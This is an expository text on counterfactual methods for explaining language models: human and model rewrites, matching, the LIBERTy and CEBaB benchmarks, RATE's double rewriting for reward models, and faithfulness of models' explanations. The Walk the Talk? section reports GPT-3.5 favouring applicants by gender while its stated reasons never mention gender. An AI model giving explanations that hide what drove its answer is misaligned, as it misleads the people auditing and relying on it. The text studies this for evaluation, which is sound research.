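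Making properties independent also means deliberately creating unusual combinations of them. In the restaurant corpus, 80 per cent of reviews praise both food and service or neither, but in the balanced design only half do. The other half are mixed reviews, which the model has had the least training on. The effect is therefore worth reporting separately for common and rare combinations, as 0.3 when the review praises the service and 0.1 when it does not. Each figure is worth reporting with the share of ordinary reviews that resemble the texts used to estimate it.

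## Rewriting texts to explain a language model

To explain a language model, researchers usually take an ordinary text, have a person or another language model change one property, and compare the explained model's scores for the two versions. They rarely assemble texts from random parts, which are less like what the model normally receives. The comparison is less reliable if the rewrite also changes other properties.

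### Human edits as a reference

Abraham and colleagues created CEBaB, the collection of edited restaurant reviews, to test methods for explaining models. A method receives a review and an edit to consider, such as changing the food from good to bad, and estimates how that edit would affect the classifier's output. Researchers can check the estimate by running the classifier on both the original review and a version that a person edited in that way.

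The output is five probabilities, one for each star rating, so the estimated and actual changes are both lists of five numbers. Abraham and colleagues measure the gap between them in three ways and average each measure over all the pairs. One measure isn't enough. Suppose a classifier has only three ratings (bad, mixed and good), and an edit changes their probabilities by −0.6, 0 and +0.6.

| Estimated change | Straight-line distance | Cosine distance | Difference in size |
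|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3, 0, +0.3 | 0.42 | 0 | 0.42 |
| +0.6, 0, −0.6 | 1.70 | 2 | 0 |

The cosine distance depends only on the direction of the effects, and the difference in size depends only on their magnitude. A method that reverses the direction of every effect can therefore score perfectly on the difference in size.

All three measures also count chance variation between edits as error, so they mix a method's bias with noise. The reference is a single edit, and another editor might have changed the score by a different amount. If edits of one kind raise the score by 1.5 stars half the time and 2.5 stars the other half, a method that always estimates an increase of 2 stars is right on average but still has an error of half a star.

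The most accurate method overall was a simple baseline. It finds another real review with the same four aspect labels as the edited one and uses the classifier's score for it. Social scientists would recognise this as exact matching on the confounders, though Abraham and colleagues call it naive. In the restaurant example, a review that praises both food and service scores 0.9. Matching it with a review that praises only the service gives the correct effect, $0.9-0.6=0.3$. If we match it with any review that doesn't praise the food, the estimate averages $0.9-0.36=0.54$, which is too high because most of those reviews don't praise the service either.

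The baseline also had more information than most of the other methods. It received the new value of the changed aspect and a classifier's predictions of the other aspects. TCAV and CausaLM, the erasure method, received neither, and CausaLM can only estimate the effect of removing a concept. Abraham and colleagues point out this unequal access. Because of it, the ranking reflects differences in information as well as in method.

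The reference effects depend on which reviews they average over. Turning a complaint about the food into praise should have the same effect as removing the complaint and then adding the praise. In the human ratings, removing a complaint raises the rating by 1.37 stars and adding praise raises it by 1.02, a total of 2.39, but the direct change raises it by only 1.84. This is probably because each figure averages over different pairs of reviews, 898 for the direct change and about 1,300 for each of the others.

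This affects the earlier comparison between people and the BERT classifier, in which good service added 0.98 stars to people's ratings and 1.42 to the classifier's. For people, the two separate steps for service add up to 1.44 stars. The human figures come from the whole dataset and the classifier's presumably come from texts outside its training set, so part of the gap may be due to differences between the reviews used.

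Five crowdworkers labelled each text, and their labels are good evidence that the edits changed the intended aspect and left the other three unchanged. The labels do not show whether an edit also made a review longer or angrier, which could easily happen because many of the edits were extensive.

### Rewriting and matching

Gat and colleagues replaced the human editors with ChatGPT and prompted it to hold the confounding concepts fixed. They also trained T5, a much smaller model, on CEBaB's human edits.

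Rewriting every text with a large model is slow and expensive, and matching can be up to 1,000 times faster. Gat and colleagues therefore trained an encoder, a network that turns each text into a vector, to find good matches. Suppose a review praises the food and decor but complains about the waiter, and the researcher wants a version with good service. The encoder learns to rank the candidates in this order:

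1. a rewrite of the same review with a friendly waiter
2. another review with good service and the same labels for the other aspects
3. a rewrite of the same review with the wrong change, such as one that drops the decor
4. a review whose other aspects differ.

The large model is needed only during training, to supply rewrites. The table gives the average error over five models being explained, 24 kinds of change and the three measures.

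| Method | One version | Average of ten versions |
|---|---|---|
| T5 trained on human edits | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| ChatGPT, with examples in the prompt | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| ChatGPT, without examples | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Matching with the trained encoder | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Matching on predicted aspects | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Random review with the new value | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Matching on propensity scores | 0.70 | 0.57 |

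Using ten versions reduced the error of every method, even random choice, which fell from 0.66 to 0.54. Averaging over more random reviews cannot remove confounding, so the error it removed was noise.

Matching on propensity scores did worse than choosing matches at random, probably because of treatment encoding. Gat and colleagues computed the scores with a classifier that predicts the concept from the text, so nearly every score should be close to 0 or 1. The nearest match for a review that criticizes the food is then a review that praises it too unclearly for the classifier to label with confidence, which makes it a poor example of praise.

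T5 was trained on the same kind of human edits that serve as the reference, so it may have succeeded partly by learning the editors' habits and not only how to change one concept.

Gat and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for counterfactual methods. They call a method order-faithful if it ranks one change above another exactly when its true average effect is larger. They prove that approximate counterfactuals are always order-faithful, while a method that uses only observed correlations can fail to be if a small, unobserved confounder is added to the data. The proof assumes that the approximate texts get the same average prediction as texts from a real intervention, which can be false if the rewriter also corrects the spelling.

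### References from known equations

Human edits are one possible standard. Toker and colleagues built another for LIBERTy, their collection of artificial texts. They wrote an equation for each concept, so they could change one concept and calculate what else would change. In their interviews with nurses, the department is a number from 0 (family practice) to 3 (emergency):

$$D=\text{round}(0.5\,G+0.4\,R+0.4+\varepsilon).$$

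$G$ is 1 for a man and 0 for a woman, $R$ is a code for race, and $\varepsilon$ is a random number. For an African American man, $G=1$ and $R=0$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.7, the sum is 1.6 and he works in psychiatry (2). For a woman with the same $\varepsilon$, the sum is 1.1 and she works in intensive care (1). GPT-4o then writes an interview from each set of values, using the same template and invented personal details for both. It always chooses its most likely next word, so this step adds no randomness.

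With these texts as the reference, the ranking of rewriting and matching reversed. The order score in the table is the share of comparisons in which a method correctly identifies which of two changes moves a predicted probability more. Guessing would give about 0.5.

| Method | Error | Order score |
|---|---|---|
| Matching, encoder trained to predict the outcome | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Exact matching on predicted concepts | 0.45 | 0.69 |
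| Matching by general similarity of the texts | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Rewriting with Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.55 | 0.49 |

Toker and colleagues suggest that language models did well on CEBaB because they edit texts much as people do. T5's results fit this explanation, but another possibility is that the benchmarks differ in what they hold fixed. CEBaB's editors tried to hold the other aspects fixed, while in LIBERTy a nurse's department can change with gender, according to an equation that Gemini wasn't given. This can't be the whole explanation, because exact matching also holds the other concepts fixed and still beat rewriting. Style may also matter, since GPT-4o wrote the reference texts and all the candidates for matching, but Gemini wrote the rewrites. Having GPT-4o do the rewriting would test this.

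The success of the encoder trained on the outcome is harder to explain. It tends to place texts with the same predicted outcome close together, so it may match a review with one that gets the same score, which makes the effect look like zero. A similar encoder did no better than random choice in Gat and colleagues' test with one match. In LIBERTy, the outcome-trained encoder had its largest lead when the explained model was DeBERTa, the same type of model as the encoder (an error of 0.16, against 0.34 for the next best method). For GPT-4o the lead was small (0.48 against 0.52). The encoder's success may therefore partly come from its similarity to the explained model.

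Toker and colleagues also compared four prompts for rewriting. They write that the best one told Gemini to hold the confounders fixed and named the mediators, and they used it in all their other experiments. But in their figures, telling Gemini to hold every other concept fixed worked better, with an error of 0.54 against 0.57 and an order score of 0.58 against 0.54. The difference is probably too small to have changed the ranking of the methods.

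Errors of this size can change an audit's findings. When GPT-4o judged job applicants, the three concepts with the largest reference effects were work experience, education and race. Estimates from rewriting had socioeconomic status in the top three instead of race, and those from the best matching method had age instead, so an auditor who looked only at the top three would have missed race with either method.

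Thirteen annotators checked samples of the texts. They could find or infer 94.2 per cent of the intended concept values, but only 84.7 per cent in the job applications. If a text doesn't express its assigned value, changing the value will usually have a smaller effect. The annotators also rated how plausible each pair was as the same person in a parallel world, giving an average of 4.44 out of 5.

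The texts in a plausible pair can still differ in ways other than the changed concept. In one published pair, the original interview calls the nurse James, but the counterfactual gives no name. Under LIBERTy's definition, this difference is part of the effect of the changed concept, because GPT-4o wrote both texts from the concept values. Someone interested in gender might consider it an accident. Averaging over many templates and invented people reduces the influence of such accidents, but not in the reference for a single text.

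### Rewriting twice

Reber and colleagues assume that rewrites are imperfect. To explain reward models, they had GPT-4o change one property of each chatbot answer. GPT-4o also corrected typing errors, even when instructed to change nothing else, so the difference in reward between an original and its rewrite includes the effect of those corrections.

The RATE method rewrites the text a second time to restore the original property, then compares the two rewrites. Both have corrected spelling, so the corrections cancel out.

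Suppose a reward model gives 4 points to a review that has no typing errors and doesn't praise the food, adds 2 for praise, and subtracts 1 for typing errors. The rewriter always corrects the errors.

| Original review | Score | First rewrite | Second rewrite | Effect from one rewrite | Effect from two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise, with errors | 5 | 4 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| No praise, with errors | 3 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
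| No praise, no errors | 4 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

With one rewrite, the corrections reduce the apparent effect in the first row and increase it in the second. If those two kinds of review are equally common, the average is 2, which is correct only because the two changes cancel out. If only the reviews with praise contain errors, as in the first and third rows, the average is 1.5. With two rewrites, the apparent effect is 2 in every row.

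This works under two assumptions. Let $Z$ be the property, $B$ everything the rewriter leaves alone, and $V$ everything else it may change. The first assumption is that the rewritten $V$ follows the same distribution whether the rewriter adds or removes the property. The second is that the score is a sum, $g(Z,B)+h(V)$, so that $V$ matters equally with and without the property. For a text that has the property, the average difference between the second and first rewrites is then

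$$g(1,B)+E[h(V'')]-g(0,B)-E[h(V')]=g(1,B)-g(0,B),$$

where $V'$ and $V''$ are the values after the first and second rewrites. The two averages of $h$ are equal and cancel. Reber and colleagues stress that these conditions are sufficient and don't claim that they always hold.

In one test, the property was whether a film review begins with a vowel, which should not affect its score. Reber and colleagues added typing errors only to the reviews that began with a vowel. One such review scored −7.6, and its first and second rewrites both scored −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives an effect of −2.0, while comparing the two rewrites gives zero. Across the collection, the estimates from single rewrites and from the raw difference moved further from zero as the errors increased, while RATE's estimates stayed close to zero.

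Another test measured the effect of a review's length on a sentiment classifier's score. As Reber and colleagues increased the share of long reviews that were positive, the raw difference in scores between long and short reviews grew strongly. The single-rewrite estimate fell slightly below zero, and RATE's estimate didn't change.

On leading reward models, RATE gave much smaller effects of length than the raw difference. Reber and colleagues conclude that the supposed bias towards long answers may be mainly an artefact of how people measured it. But the two figures also measure different things. The raw difference compares the rewards of naturally long and short answers, and the long ones may contain more information. RATE measures how the reward changes when GPT-4o lengthens or shortens an answer.

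RATE cannot separate the effect of a property from the effect of a change that always accompanies it. In one published example, a positive answer lists what a degree in criminal justice prepares people to do. GPT-4o made it negative by listing what the degree does not enable them to do, which presumably also made it false. The answer's score fell from 0.107 to 0.039, then rose to 0.109 after the second rewrite made it positive again. The estimated effect is 0.07 whether the negative answer is compared with the original or with the second rewrite, and nobody can tell how much of it comes from the negative tone rather than the false information.

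Another example casts doubt on the second assumption. The original answer is a request for the user to explain the term "task rabbit". To make it positive, GPT-4o replaced the question with an explanation of the service, and the negative version that followed was also an explanation. The single-rewrite effect of 0.031 includes the change from question to explanation. RATE's estimate of 0.014 excludes that change, but it measures the effect of tone in an explanation, which might differ from its effect in a question.

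A third rewrite would test whether the rewriter's other changes cancel. The first and third rewrites have the same property, so they should get the same score on average. If the score keeps rising or falling, those changes are accumulating.

### Concept effects and stated reasons

Researchers can also ask a language model to explain its own answers and compare those explanations with estimated effects. In an example from *Walk the Talk?*, GPT-3.5 had to choose between two applicants for a nursing job. It chose a 26-year-old woman over a 54-year-old man in 74 per cent of 100 trials. When the researchers swapped only the genders, it chose the older applicant, now a woman, in 70 per cent. Its explanations mentioned age and skills but never gender.

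To do this for many questions, the researchers had GPT-4o list the concepts in each question and rewrite the question with one concept changed or removed. They measured a concept's effect by how much the rewrite changed the distribution of answers from the model under study. They also recorded how often that model's explanations implied that the concept had mattered. Their faithfulness score is the correlation between a concept's effect and how often the explanations implied it mattered. Because each question has few concepts, they estimated this correlation with a statistical model that pools information across questions.

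| Explained model | Questions about social bias | Medical exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

The 90 per cent intervals in brackets overlap so much that the ranking of these older models is uncertain. Each column is based on only 30 questions, with 50 answers to each version.

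The individual cases are more informative. One question describes a rich man and a low-income man at a bake sale and asks who is incompetent. All three models nearly always declined to choose, and the GPT models gave the ambiguity of the question as their reason. When a rewrite removed the mention of wealth, the GPT models often chose the man who had asked for help. The rewritten question was no less ambiguous, so the mention of wealth had contributed to their caution. The researchers attribute this to safety training.

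They also checked 100 of the rewrites by hand and found faults in 6 per cent of those about social bias and 10 per cent of the medical ones. In one faulty rewrite, GPT-4o was supposed to swap the races of a Black man and a White woman but also swapped their genders, so the measured "effect of race" includes the effect of gender. In another, it deleted an ultrasound finding from a question that still asked about "this adnexal mass".

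These fault rates are low, and the researchers checked every rewrite behind the individual cases they report. But they checked for differences that people notice, such as a second concept changing, and a model's output may also change with smaller differences in wording. This problem is more serious because they measure effects with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative, so the effects of these differences cannot cancel out in an average. Suppose a model chooses each of two answers half the time, and harmless changes of wording move the first answer's share to 60 per cent in one rewrite and 40 per cent in another. The signed changes average zero, but the divergence is 0.02 both times.

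Many of the reported effects are about that small. For one medical question, all nine concepts had effects between 0.02 and 0.06 on GPT-4o's answers. The researchers rescale the effects within each question to the same spread before correlating them with the explanations, so tiny differences between these nine count as much as large differences in other questions. A few rewrites that change the wording but keep every concept would show how large an effect wording alone can have.

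GPT-4o also judged which concepts the explanations named. Since it was one of the explained models, the annotator and the model may share errors.

### Measuring what else changed

The five studies differ in how they checked the rewrites, where their labels came from and which texts they averaged over.

| Study | Check that only the property changed | Source of the labels | Texts in the average |
|---|---|---|---|
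| Abraham and colleagues | Five crowdworkers per text, for the four aspects | The same crowdworkers | Pairs from the same original review |
| Gat and colleagues | Comparison with the effects of human edits | Crowdworkers, and classifiers for matching | 24 kinds of change, weighted equally |
| Toker and colleagues | Plausibility ratings of 312 reference pairs | The values used to write the texts | Up to three random changes per text |
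| Reber and colleagues | Reading examples, and comparing scores after two rewrites | Mostly existing labels in the datasets | All texts, or those with or without the property |
| *Walk the Talk?* | The researchers' review of 100 rewrites | GPT-4o | 30 questions per dataset |

Gat and colleagues, who use ten rewrites of each text, come closest to following the social scientists' advice to use many versions. But all ten come from one rewriter, so averaging them won't remove an unintended change that it makes every time. Using several people or models as rewriters would help to reveal such changes.

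None of the five routinely measures a suspected confounder afterwards, as Fong and Grimmer did with the dates in their texts about Hong Kong. This would be easy, because both versions of every text are available. A researcher can count the words, typing errors or exclamation marks in each version and check whether the counts changed along with the property.

The same counts allow a simple sensitivity analysis for RATE. If the rewriter's other changes depend on the direction of the rewrite, but the score is still a sum, the bias is

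$$E[h(V)\mid\text{property added}]-E[h(V)\mid\text{property removed}].$$

Suppose RATE estimates that praise of the food raises a classifier's score by 0.20, and that the rewrites with praise are 12 words longer on average than those without. The researcher adds neutral sentences of various lengths to randomly chosen reviews and finds that each extra word raises the score by 0.005. Length accounts for $12\times0.005=0.06$ of the 0.20. It could explain the whole effect only if the difference were 40 words.

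Subtracting the 0.06 leaves 0.14 for the praise itself. A restaurant owner should not subtract it, because customers who add praise also write more.
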